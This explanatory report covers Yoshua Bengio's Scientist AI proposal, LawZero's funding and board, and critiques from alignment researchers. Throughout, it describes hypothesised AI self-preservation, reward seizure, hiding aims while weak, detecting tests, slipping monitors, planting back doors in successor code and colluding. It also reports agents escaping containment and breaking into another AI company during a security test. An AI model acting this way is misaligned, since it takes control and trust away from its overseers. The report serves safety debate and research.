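# How researchers, AI companies and governments responded to the Scientist AI proposal

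## What Bengio proposed, and how the proposal changed

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would form hypotheses about the world and give probabilities for answers, but would have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio first sketched it in May 2023. He is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped lay the foundations of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which today's AI systems are based. In June 2025 he founded a Montreal nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. He offers it as a response to the leading AI companies' efforts to build AI agents. He thinks agents more capable than humans could escape human control, with consequences as severe as human extinction.

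In 2023 Bengio presented the idea as a way to do without agents. He later presented it as a safety check on agents that other people build, and by 2026 also as the core of a safe agent. Many critics dispute only one of these claims, so it matters which version they had read.

### Why agents worry him

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions to bring about a goal. A program that answers a question about train times is hardly an agent, but it becomes one if it is given a browser, a bank card and the instruction to get someone to Berlin by Friday. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness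 is a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning over losing. They claim that a system needs all three before it can pose the dangers they fear. Scientist AI is therefore meant to be intelligent but have no goals and almost no affordances.

Goals are the hard part because, on this account, developers don't really choose them. A large language model first learns to predict text that humans wrote, and may pick up human drives in the process. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for certain outcomes, so it learns to do whatever earns the reward. Developers can seldom specify exactly what they want, and a powerful optimiser may find loopholes in what they do specify. Even if the goal is stated perfectly, the model may learn a similar one that produces good behaviour during training but bad behaviour after release.

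Bengio and his co-authors expect capable agents to try to stay switched on, gain resources and avoid interference, whatever their original instructions, because these make almost any goal easier to reach. They also argue that an agent could get the most reward by seizing the mechanism that hands it out, and would then have a lasting reason to stop people from taking back control. While the agent was weaker than the people in charge, it would be rational for it to hide these aims, even if nobody had programmed it to be malicious.

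Bengio and his colleagues argue for caution because they consider the likelihood of catastrophe unknown and its severity extreme. In an April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio said that nobody, himself included, has a guarantee that the companies' present methods will fail, but that even a 1% chance of something really bad was too much for him.

The remedy isn't entirely new either. Researchers have long discussed oracle AI, which only answers questions, and tool AI, which people use as an instrument and which does not act on its own. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly isolated oracle can affect the world through its answers, for instance by persuading the people who control it to give it more control. Bengio's proposal has the same problem, and much of his design is meant to address it.

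### From pure scientist to guardrail, 2023 and 2024

Bengio made the most sweeping version of his proposal, a full alternative to AI agents, in *AI Scientists*, a blog post of 7 May 2023. He modelled the system on an idealised scientist who builds theories from observations and answers questions about them. People would still ask the questions and take the actions. He granted that such a system could not wash the dishes, but said it could help to find out how diseases work or which materials capture carbon dioxide. Because it would never act on its own, people could benefit from it without first solving the alignment problem (getting an AI's goals to match what people want). He therefore proposed banning powerful autonomous systems unless someone proves them safe.

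Bengio has since revised the post, without giving a date, and added two passages that its first readers did not see. One says that the same system could make other AI systems safe by predicting the harm their actions might do. The other splits the design in two. An "AI Scientist" generates theories and is, he writes, the safest kind of AI. A second network, the "AI Agent", learns from the AI Scientist to answer questions. He calls it an agent because answers to "how do I achieve this goal?" can steer actions.

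Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for weighing theories against evidence, runs through every version. A theory's posterior probability (its probability once the data are in) is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the theory gives to the data:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

Bengio's scheme gives simpler theories a larger prior, which halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. To answer a question, the system averages the answers of all the theories, each weighted by its posterior. No computer can do this exactly for theories about the whole world, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the result.

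In early 2024, Bengio applied this machinery to actions in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He proposed that an AI should not take an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm from it. The correct theory must be among the plausible ones, since it accounts best for the data, so if no plausible theory predicts harm, the correct one doesn't either. Bengio acknowledged that this rule can fail if the network has missed a theory. A network that gives no weight to the right explanation can be confidently wrong about harm, and drawing more samples from it won't reveal the gap. As a partial remedy, he suggested giving it the whole scientific literature, so that it would miss only the theories that humans also miss.

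In August 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which supported the idea with a theorem and narrowed it to a guardrail, a system that estimates the risk of harm from an AI's proposed output or action and blocks it if that risk exceeds a set limit. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, the majority may outvote the member who is right. Always adopting the most alarming forecast is safe, but it gives a far-fetched theory as much weight as a well-supported one. The method therefore looks for the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, and uses that theory's forecast as an upper limit on the risk.

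In an invented example, three theories survive the data with posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chance of harm under them is 1%, 5% and 40% respectively. The weighted average is about 6%. Multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of harm gives 0.006, 0.015 and 0.04. The method selects the theory with the largest product, which here is the least probable one, and treats the risk as 40%. With a threshold of 10%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, and one that used the 40% figure would block it.

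Bengio and colleagues prove that, when the observations are independent draws from one source, the true probability of harm eventually stays at or below this ceiling. The theorem guarantees that some amount of data is enough but doesn't specify how much. The true theory must also start with a prior above zero, and someone still has to supply data that carry information about harm, which they leave to future work. The claim is more modest than that of May 2023, because the paper deals with screening an agent's actions and doesn't claim that the world can do without agents.

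### The design of February 2025

Bengio and his co-authors described the whole design without equations in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The design has two components. A world model generates theories that explain observations, stated as claims about causes and effects. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, given those theories. For example, it might return a probability of 0.7 that a patient with certain symptoms will recover on a certain drug. The probability should stay well away from 0 and 1 when the evidence is thin.

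Several features are meant to keep the system from having goals. The inference machine keeps no memory from one question to the next, so the same question always gets the same answer. The training objective has a single best solution, with one right probability per question, so in principle the system cannot choose among answers for their effects. A real network would only approximate this solution, and the system has to reject self-contradictory questions, which have no single right answer. Because a forecast can make itself true, as an election forecast might, users could also ask about an imaginary world in which the answer has no influence on events.

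The design also separates the observation that someone wrote X from the claim that X is true. The system must infer whether X is true, alongside other possible reasons the author wrote it, such as what they hoped to gain. Bengio and colleagues connect this with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it internally represents as true even where a human would say something else.

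They foresee three uses. The first is helping scientists. The system would propose theories and suggest which experiments would most reduce uncertainty, and humans would run the experiments and feed back the results. They argue that much of science could proceed this way without an agent. The second is as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed action against every plausible reading of the safety rules and blocks it if the risk is too high. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. The third is helping humans research whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how. An untrusted agent used for this research might slip back doors into the designs it proposed, which they hope Scientist AI would not do.

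In the short term, Bengio and his colleagues would fine-tune an existing language model to act as a guardrail, with weaker safety assurances. In the long term, they would train a system from scratch, because a model that has already learned to imitate people may have acquired human-like agency. Only the long-term system would fully fit their description of Scientist AI as "safe by design", meaning that its safety comes from how it is built and does not depend on later corrections.

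Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and including the new observations in the next question. They list this as a danger that calls for guardrails, security measures and law. But they also suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for controlling powerful agents. This matters for the replies because readers could take the paper as a case against agents or as a way to build one.

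### LawZero and the return of the agent

By 22 April 2025, Bengio was already saying in public that his approach might lead to safe agents (Bengio, 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*). LawZero followed on 3 June, with philanthropic backing. Its goal, according to Bengio's website, is a machine "both highly capable and safe-by-design", which leaves open whether the machine would be an agent.

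Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because he thought his latest research pointed to a technical solution. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 16 April 2026, he gave a more specific reason, saying that about eight months of mathematical work had turned his intuitions into stated conditions for a guarantee. Wiblin, the host, said he had understood Scientist AI as something like a weather model, which makes forecasts but has no stake in the weather. Bengio replied that his own presentations were partly to blame, because they had focused on predictors without goals. He said the guardrail would come first, followed by an agent with the same guarantees.

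His explanation fits 2025, when both the paper and the talk mentioned a later agent. It fits May 2023 less well, because the original post offered a way to avoid agents, and people who responded to it as such had read it correctly.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026) narrowed the focus to one component, a predictor that gives the probability that a statement is true. It roughly replaces the inference machine of 2025. Before training, software would label most text as a record that someone made a claim, and would present only things like measurements and proofs as plain fact. Bengio's example in the April interview was the flat Earth. However many people write that the Earth is flat, the model should still find that a group with false beliefs explains the writing better than a flat planet does.

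The word "disinterested" in the title has a technical meaning based on consequence invariance, the condition that training never rewards a predictor for the effects its answers have in the world. Any agency a system needs would come from "scaffolding" outside the predictor. This is code that people can inspect, which sends questions to the predictor and withholds an answer when the estimated risk of harm passes a threshold.

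Bengio and colleagues argue that, under stated assumptions, training would very rarely produce a dangerous predictor. Their claim does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people using an honest predictor for harmful ends. They give requirements for the software that sorts the data, but no finished algorithm. They also state that their guarantees do not prevent developers from using the predictor as part of an agentic system.

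Some outside researchers now describe Scientist AI mainly as a supervisor for AI agents. In *AI Safety* (September 2026), the predictor supervises an agentic scaffold as one of several overlapping safeguards. For example, the scaffold might propose deploying a software patch, and the predictor would estimate the likely consequences.

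## The case made by supporters and funders

Bengio himself has made the fullest case for funding Scientist AI, part of it with his co-authors in February 2025 and the rest in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He makes two independent arguments. The first is that the companies' safety methods may fail and the harm could be enormous, so somebody should pay for a different design. The second is that governments would find AI much easier to regulate if a safe and competitive design existed.

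### The argument from precaution

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how likely a catastrophic loss of control is. They cite survey evidence that many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10%, while other respected researchers expect a good outcome. In April Bengio said the true figure might be 0.1%, 1% or 90%, and that the same person can sound reassuring one day and worried the next.

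Bengio and his co-authors invoke the precautionary principle for risks of this kind. Under this principle, people should not take a possibly disastrous action until they have assessed the risk, even if nobody has proved that disaster would follow. Biologists have applied it to gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, and environmental scientists to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Bengio thinks that for AI it means society should spend far more on safety research and give companies stronger incentives to protect the public.

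The argument so far gives no reason to prefer Scientist AI to any other safety measure. Someone could accept it and still conclude that companies should work harder on their existing methods, or that governments should ban superintelligent AI. So Bengio also has to argue that the existing methods aren't good enough. He calls them patching. A company trains a model, finds that it misbehaves, and then trains the misbehaviour away or adds monitors. He compares this to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing.

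One of his reasons is that the most advanced models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good result may show only that the model noticed the test. Another is that the monitors companies use to watch an agent may be unreliable. If the monitor is a small, specialised network, a cleverer agent may find its blind spots. A company can instead use a full-sized language model, but it trained that model in much the same way as the agent and has much the same reasons to distrust it. Bengio compares that choice to hiring a prison guard whom the prisoners can corrupt. Wiblin gave the example of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced the week before. As far as he could tell from the company's documents on Mythos, Anthropic was using the model to monitor itself.

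Bengio worries most about companies using such systems to design their successors, because a deceptive AI could leave back doors in the code. He called this the "most crazy, dangerous bet" that companies were on track to make.

Bengio objects that patching comes with no strong assurance that it will work, though none of this proves that it will fail. A defender of the companies could answer that engineers rely on many things without a mathematical guarantee, and that people trust drugs and bridges because someone tested them. The disagreement is then about whether testing is still reliable when the system being tested may be able to detect the test.

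Bengio also gives a reason to fund Scientist AI over other work on AI that is safe by design. He thinks that work is important, but says the dominant approach requires a mathematical formula for harm that gives 1 if a harmful event happens and 0 if it doesn't. He considers such a formula practically impossible to write for anything that involves people and society. Scientist AI would instead work with ordinary language and assign probabilities to its possible meanings. For example, if an agent proposed to send a firm's customer list to a supplier, the safety rules might be read as forbidding this as a breach of privacy or allowing it as routine business. Scientist AI would give a probability of harm somewhere between what the two readings imply, and a strict guardrail would block the action. It would presumably block some harmless actions too.

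Bengio concludes that society should try several approaches at once. He told 80,000 Hours that his own method might not work, but that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try it. He also acknowledged that everyone, himself included, is biased towards their own work.

Yoshua Bengio wants funding in stages. LawZero would train small models from scratch with the new method and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. It would also continue training a larger existing model with the new method and measure whether the model deceived people less as training went on. He thinks hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for this proof of concept. A full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions, and he hopes early results will persuade somebody to fund one. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to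 deceive humans*, which relays an interview he gave to the Guardian, reports that he described the same plan at the launch. He wanted to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would fund it at full scale.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that Scientist AI is a good bet. Supporters of almost any untested idea could claim it has some small chance of preventing extinction, so high stakes alone are no reason to favor one idea over the others. Bengio answers that his design has a mathematical argument behind it and that developers could build it with the tools they already use, so it need not take a decade. People who doubt either claim can accept everything he says about precaution and still fund other work.

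### What a safe design would change for governments

Bengio attributes the risks that AI companies take more to competition than to bad intentions. If one company holds back a dangerous model, its rivals release theirs and take its customers. Each company therefore does best by going ahead, whatever the others do, and together they run risks that all of them would rather avoid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Governments are in a similar position, because each expects AI to bring economic growth and fears that safety rules would give a rival country the advantage.

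He thinks a design that was both safe and capable would change these calculations. Companies could adopt it without falling behind, and would have a commercial reason to do so. Governments could require developers to show independent scientists that their systems were safe, and companies that complied could still compete. Today a strict version of that rule might amount to a ban, because Bengio says no company knows how to give strong guarantees and stay competitive. Even if a safe design were available, he would still want the law, because some developers would choose a dangerous one. When LawZero launched in June 2025, TIME reported that he saw technical work as only part of the solution and thought regulation would have to make sure that companies adopted safe practices.

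The argument fails if the safe design isn't competitive. When Bengio said that most companies would choose safety if they could also have capability, Wiblin replied, "Depending on the cost." Wiblin estimated that using Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computing bill, since a developer would have to train two models, and Bengio agreed that this was about right. If the safe system turned out much weaker or much more expensive, a government that required it would face the same trade-off it does now. Bengio doesn't expect that, but he said LawZero still had to build the system.

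Jonathan Barry makes a version of this case for Canadian readers in Be Giant's November 2026 essay *How to keep AI in check?* He writes that policymakers concentrate on the effects of AI, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs, but should first ask how to build AI that stays under human control. He argues that regulation alone can't answer that question because a technical problem needs a technical foundation. According to Barry, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

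Bengio expects less from the technology than Barry does. By April 2026 he thought a worldwide dictatorship built on AI was probably a greater danger than losing control of AI, partly because he now saw a way to prevent loss of control. A small group could still use an honest AI to dominate everyone else, and someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

Bengio proposes a treaty under which a group of countries would develop AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments could together oppress the rest of the world, or that one of them could later seize control of the group. Bengio replied that the coalition should start with democracies and bind its members to a clear mission, but he didn't claim that this was sure to work.

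Scientist AI would give the smaller countries in this plan something to offer. Wiblin suggested that a coalition such as Canada, Britain, the European Union and Australia was unlikely to beat the leading American companies at building the same kind of AI, but might have a chance with a different kind. Bengio agreed, and added that countries with more reliable AI would have leverage in negotiations. This gives even a government with no view on human extinction a reason to fund the project.

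### Who has paid for it

At the launch on 3 June 2025, LawZero (2025) named five donors from the project's incubation phase, without giving amounts: the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving; Schmidt Sciences, a research funder founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt; and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. TIME put the total at nearly $30 million and noted that even ten times as much would be tiny beside the roughly $200 billion technology giants had spent on AI the year before. LawZero had 15 staff at the time, and according to SiliconANGLE (2025), Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, which would be until the end of 2026.

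The Gates Foundation followed on 25 August 2025 with a grant for work on AI safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero (2025) said that this brought its total above US$35 million. It did not disclose the size of the grant, as The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* noted. Bengio was still giving a figure of about $35 million from philanthropy in April 2026, so the philanthropic total seems to have grown little, if at all, in the eight months between. (Barry's essay has $40 million at the launch without naming a currency. This may be the original sum in Canadian dollars.)

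In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, but did not say how much. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million of public money.

In January 2026, LawZero appointed Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, to chair its new board (LawZero, 2026). The other members were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded; John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce; and Bengio himself. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council.

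### What the backing shows

LawZero (2026) wrote in its announcement of the Canadian and German funding that the investment "signals strong confidence in LawZero's technical approach". Any grant is weaker evidence of confidence than this suggests, because by Bengio's own argument, a donor who thought Scientist AI had a one-in-twenty chance of working could still have good reason to fund it.

LawZero's announcements reveal little about what its donors think of the design. LawZero quoted only Bengio in the launch release, only Bengio and his co-president Sam Ramadori on the Gates grant, and only Ramadori on the Nvidia donation. Some of the gifts also make sense without much faith in the whole plan. Safety benchmarks, for instance, would be useful to other researchers even if Scientist AI failed. Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, describes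 Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute as existential-risk funders. Such funders exist to reduce the danger that Bengio describes, so their gifts suggest that they think the project is worth trying, but don't show how likely they think it is to succeed.

The board seats are even weaker evidence about the technical plan. Bengio is the only AI researcher among the six members. LawZero asked the board and council to oversee its strategy, help raise money, guide its plans for computing power and extend its international presence. Bengio told Goldman that he wanted the board's help with decisions that were "not just technical", such as whom to work with and how to keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination". Harari or Rose could do all this well without any opinion on whether the predictor's training would give it goals. Pisano's seat is also not an independent endorsement,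 because Mila incubated LawZero and remains its operating partner.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, is probably the best-known person who shares Bengio's fears about AI. Goldman reports that Hinton, like Bengio, grew increasingly worried after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That worry doesn't necessarily mean he supports Scientist AI, or AI without agency in general.

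Much the same is true of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Bengio and colleagues cite both for the comparison between building uncontrolled superhuman agents and creating a new species smarter than humans. The cited works date from 2018 and 2019, years before Bengio sketched his proposal, so they support his account of the danger but can't count as support for the design. Tegmark has a closer link to LawZero because he is president of the Future of Life Institute, which donated to it, but the donation doesn't show that he personally endorses the design.

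People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. In 2023 Bengio and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI went on to build the kind of agents that Bengio wants to replace or restrain.

Barry, by contrast, endorses Scientist AI itself, as do Bengio's twelve co-authors on the February 2025 paper. The co-authors are better informed than Barry, but they are judging a design they helped draw up.

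### Optimism, and then a call to stop

Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Now he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals, and increasingly sure that they could do it "in a reasonable number of years". Goldman adds that, by Bengio's own admission, few of the researchers and organisations focused on catastrophic AI risk share this view, though they are the people most likely to agree with his premises.

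Bengio was optimistic that a solution exists, but over 2026 he grew more worried about whether it would arrive in time. In September, he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* about a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their containment, tried to evade detection and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them.

In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio called for a stop to the advance towards ever more capable systems. He said that he expected things to go wrong sooner than he had before the appearance of Mythos, with its hacking abilities, and the Hugging Face incident that July. In that incident, the evaluation group METR reported in August, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company during a security test. Bengio objected in particular that most computing power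 was going into training the next generation of models, when people could be using the existing ones to benefit society.

He had also become more critical of the companies' safety researchers. In April he had said that people should pursue their approach and his side by side. Now he said that even these researchers were, in some ways, contributing to the race.

The call to stop is consistent with the optimism of January, since LawZero's plan had always depended on having enough time. But Bengio also told CBS News that LawZero had shifted its research towards shorter-term goals, to show sooner that AI can be trained in a way that doesn't almost systematically produce cheating. If that work relies on adapting existing models, which would lack the mathematical guarantees, donors who gave because of those guarantees will have to wait longer for them.

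Bengio explained the new kind of training with an analogy about drivers. He said today's AI is like a driver who is rewarded for arriving early and learns to slow down only near speed detectors. He wants a driver who believes that God is watching and that hiding anything is impossible. This driver still wants to reach a destination, so the analogy fits the safe agent Bengio now hopes to build much better than the predictor without goals that he started with.

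He still described himself as "an optimist by nature". He said people can change course quickly once they see a danger, and gave the example of the pandemic, when governments acted without waiting a decade for an international agreement.

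## Alignment researchers who see the old oracle problem

Many alignment researchers share Bengio's fear of powerful agents. Quite a few also found his remedy familiar, because they had spent years arguing over whether an AI that only answers questions would be safe. Their replies appeared mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where both professionals and amateurs post, often under user names. Readers therefore have to judge most of these replies by their arguments rather than by the writer's reputation.

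### The tool AI debate of 2012

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His second objection, which a LessWrong user reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

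Karnofsky thought a far more intelligent system could work the same way. One reader summarised his argument with an example: someone could ask a tool AI how to cure cancer, get back a plan with its justification, and check that the plan didn't work by killing or badly altering the patients. Another reader noted that tools and agents differ little, since both search for a good plan, which a tool then displays and an agent carries out. If programmers can separate the planning from the step after it, they can turn any tool into an agent by replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan".

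Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He described Karnofsky's system as a planning oracle that does not modify itself, and treated this objection as the one he personally had to answer. A colleague who worked on the response with him later said it argued that tool AI has safety problems of its own, and that anyone trying to build a safe AI already has to study tool designs along with the alternatives.

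One possible safety problem that readers of the exchange raised is that giving an answer is also an action. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system replies that there is no cure and that death is near. The patient despairs and dies, so the forecast comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. A defender of tools replied that programmers would have to build in such behaviour deliberately, because a normal tool would work out the answer first and decide separately how to present it. Another reader countered that a general-purpose predictor would have plenty of data about its own past behaviour and might take the effects of its answers into account by default.

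Another commenter doubted that calling a system a tool made it much easier to design. They argued that most ways of building a very intelligent machine are deadly, and that getting the mathematics right is nearly as hard for a tool as for an agent, though they allowed that tools might be somewhat safer.

*Tools want to become agents*, a later LessWrong post, adds a problem that arises even if the tool has no wishes. A good plan makes the most effective use of the resources of the person who asked for it, and the AI itself may be the most powerful of these. The best plan could therefore be to let the AI act on its own, and an honest tool would recommend that.

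The most influential objection was that tools would lose to agents in competition. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argued that tools would be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents, because agents act on their own and learn how to learn. For example, a trading firm whose AI waits for a person to approve each order will lose to one whose AI places the orders itself. If Gwern is right, companies would abandon tools even if Karnofsky was correct about their safety.

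Language models later gave both sides some support. Developers trained them to predict existing text, with no goal in the outside world, and they were far more general than Google Maps. One critic of Gwern's essay argued that agents would be useful for some things, but that training on static data was hard to beat as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. On the other side, a commenter recalled that in June 2020 someone needed only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous.

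A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later judged both camps "fairly wrong", since AI had become very general but was still hardly agentic. That judgment now looks weaker, because companies have since trained their models to be agents, as Gwern had expected.

### Replies to the 2023 sketch

The day after Bengio published *AI Scientists*, a LessWrong user reposted it on the site, called it structurally very similar to the old tool AI proposals, and recommended Gwern's essay as the best response. Another user wrote that Bengio seemed to be roughly where Karnofsky had been ten years earlier. This user thought both men were sane and hoped that similar arguments would persuade them both. Several commenters were glad that such a prominent researcher now took the danger of extinction seriously, and one wanted someone to fund Bengio's lab to study the idea's pros and cons.

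One reader asked whether the AI was supposed to be safe because it could not act, so that even a hostile system could do no harm, or because it would have no drive to do harm. Bengio's post supported both readings, since he wrote that the system would not act in the world and that its training would make no reference to goals.

If the AI is safe only because it can't act, that safety disappears as soon as somebody connects it to a browser. Some of the safety might survive the connection if the AI has no harmful drive, and Bengio's later designs rely increasingly on the absence of such a drive.

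A commenter who agreed with Bengio's policy argued that developers should stop at tools, which would provide most of the benefits of AI at a fraction of the danger. But the commenter saw a weak point in how easily a tool could become an agent. Someone might only need to put the AI scientist inside a program like AutoGPT, which repeatedly prompts a language model to pursue a goal. The commenter noted that societies have mostly refrained from cloning humans, but that people find cloning more repugnant than AI and have less money to make from it.

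Another reply was that people would only have to delay building agents until they had used tool AI to solve the alignment problem. The LessWrong user mattmacdermott made a similar point in a separate discussion. If tool AI is a temporary strategy, a fairly small group of leading developers would have to cooperate for a while, which is easier than getting everyone to cooperate indefinitely. This assumes that the group stays small and that tool AI is good enough at safety research to solve the alignment problem.

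Other readers thought the AI scientist might make other people's agents more dangerous. A rogue agent wouldn't have to be very capable to be dangerous if it could consult a brilliant AI scientist or read the results humans obtained from one.

The most detailed response was an annotated reply on the Alignment Forum that went through Bengio's post section by section. Its author did not object to the mathematics, but worried about Bengio's plan to have AI do the science and humans decide what to do with it, because many humans, including scientists, have bad ethics. The author argued that the AI would speed up technology enormously, while the proposal offered little to improve human judgement except better education, which is slow.

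The author concluded that AI would also have to take over moral reasoning. Humans would only report what feels good or bad to them, and the AI would infer the ethical theory. But the author argued that an AI better than people at both science and ethics might as well act, and that the results would probably be better than if people kept that power. Bengio's proposal would therefore be insufficient until someone solved the problem of human ethics, after which there would be no need to take agency away from AI.

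This is a good argument that a safe scientist is not enough, and Bengio agreed, writing in the same post that the political problem would remain. It is a much weaker argument for building agents, because it depends on having an AI with reliably superhuman ethics. Bengio's reason for avoiding agents in 2023 was that nobody knew how to give an AI reliable goals of any kind. A commenter argued that an AI going rogue and people misusing an AI are separate problems, and that a design that solved only the first would still be worth promoting.

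The annotator also compared the proposal with plans at OpenAI and at Conjecture, a London AI safety company. Both wanted to build a limited AI to help with alignment research, then replace it with a successor it had helped design. Bengio's scientist looked more permanent. He has since moved towards their position, and from 2025 he described helping to build safer superintelligent AI as one of the scientist's main uses.

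### The chess classifier

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of their paper on LessWrong, which gave critics more to respond to. The paper explained goals by contrasting a chess program, which has them, with a classifier, which sorts things into categories. According to the paper, a classifier has no goals as long as its training rewards it only for giving a high probability to what was actually observed.

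The user raymond d objected that he could easily train an AI to rate the quality of a chess move in a given position. If its owner always plays the highest-rated move, the owner has a chess-playing AI, even though the only change is that people now call the network's outputs moves. He added that a language model is also "merely" predicting the next piece of text, so being able to describe a system in harmless terms doesn't show that it is harmless.

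The example is a good one, but it shows less than it seems to. The classifier's owner supplies the goal of winning by asking for moves that tend to win. An owner who wanted to lose to a child could use the same network to pick the lowest-rated moves. The network doesn't adjust its ratings to make the owner win, and a system that did would be an agent in the sense that worries Bengio. Still, an owner who plays the top-rated moves will beat nearly everybody, and the opponent has no reason to care whether the network or its owner has the goal of winning.

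raymond d had other objections. Bengio and his colleagues had written that Scientist AI would have no awareness of its own situation and no lasting goals. He thought a powerful system that generates hypotheses about the world would probably generate some about itself. The equivalent of a lasting goal could also arise wherever its model of the world failed to line up with reality, even if it had no hidden goals and never made an inaccurate prediction.

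He also doubted two of the safeguards. One was the designers' plan to ask the AI about an imaginary world in which its answer has no effect, which he said would fail if AIs colluded. This objection is strong when a predictor is guarding an agent, because the agent has something to gain. It is harder to see why two predictors without goals would collude, so the objection seems to work against a predictor alone only if the predictor already has a goal.

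The designers had also relied on the training objective having a single best solution. raymond d replied that several models of the world might fit all the data, and each might answer every question consistently but differently. A superintelligent AI could choose among them without people being able to tell. In principle the design avoids this problem, because the ideal system averages over all the theories that fit instead of picking one. The formal safety argument Bengio published in 2026 has to show that the slack in a real network is harmless.

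raymond d was "excited by the direction", but didn't think it gave any assurance of safety or any fundamental advantage over other approaches.

### Agency as a spectrum

The main reply came from mattmacdermott, whose user name matches the name of Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper. He said that the paper represented Bengio's views more than his own, and gave his own version of the case. He argued that how likely developers are to create a dangerous agent depends on what they reward in training. In his view, the danger rises if the reward depends on outcomes in the world, if those outcomes are far in the future, if the system gets rapid feedback from the world, and if a lot of the world lies between the system and the outcome.

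One extreme is a system that takes many actions every second for years, with training that reinforces whatever raises a company's stock price. mattmacdermott thought that a competent system of this kind was almost guaranteed to be a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning on current language models is far from this extreme, since the tasks are shorter and have less to do with the outside world. At the other extreme, the score depends only on the output itself, such as the probability the system gave to the right answer, so the training doesn't select for being good at causing outcomes.

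He granted that there were exceptions. Developers could get an agent by training a predictor to copy the outputs of a stock-price agent. Somebody could add scaffolding that calls the model repeatedly and carries out its answers. Researchers also don't understand training well enough to rule out a predictor becoming an agent by accident. But he couldn't see how anyone could think every point on the spectrum was equally dangerous.

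raymond d didn't think so either. He agreed that there was a spectrum and that the design would probably push away from agency. What remained of his objection was that the paper drew the line too sharply, and that its safeguards looked likely to fail against superhuman abilities. He couldn't tell how much of this was real disagreement and how much came from the authors trying to be brief for a general audience. In fact the paper does treat agency as a matter of degree. His complaint fits its more confident phrases, such as the claim that Scientist AI has no persistent goals.

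The two still differed over how easily agents emerge. According to raymond d, a system that learns to predict people over long periods will learn how people get what they want. A model that can predict a deceptive person might draw the analogy to itself, and any good enough predictor will at least know how to get around a guardrail. Bengio's design depends on keeping such knowledge separate from any drive to use it, which connects this dispute to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

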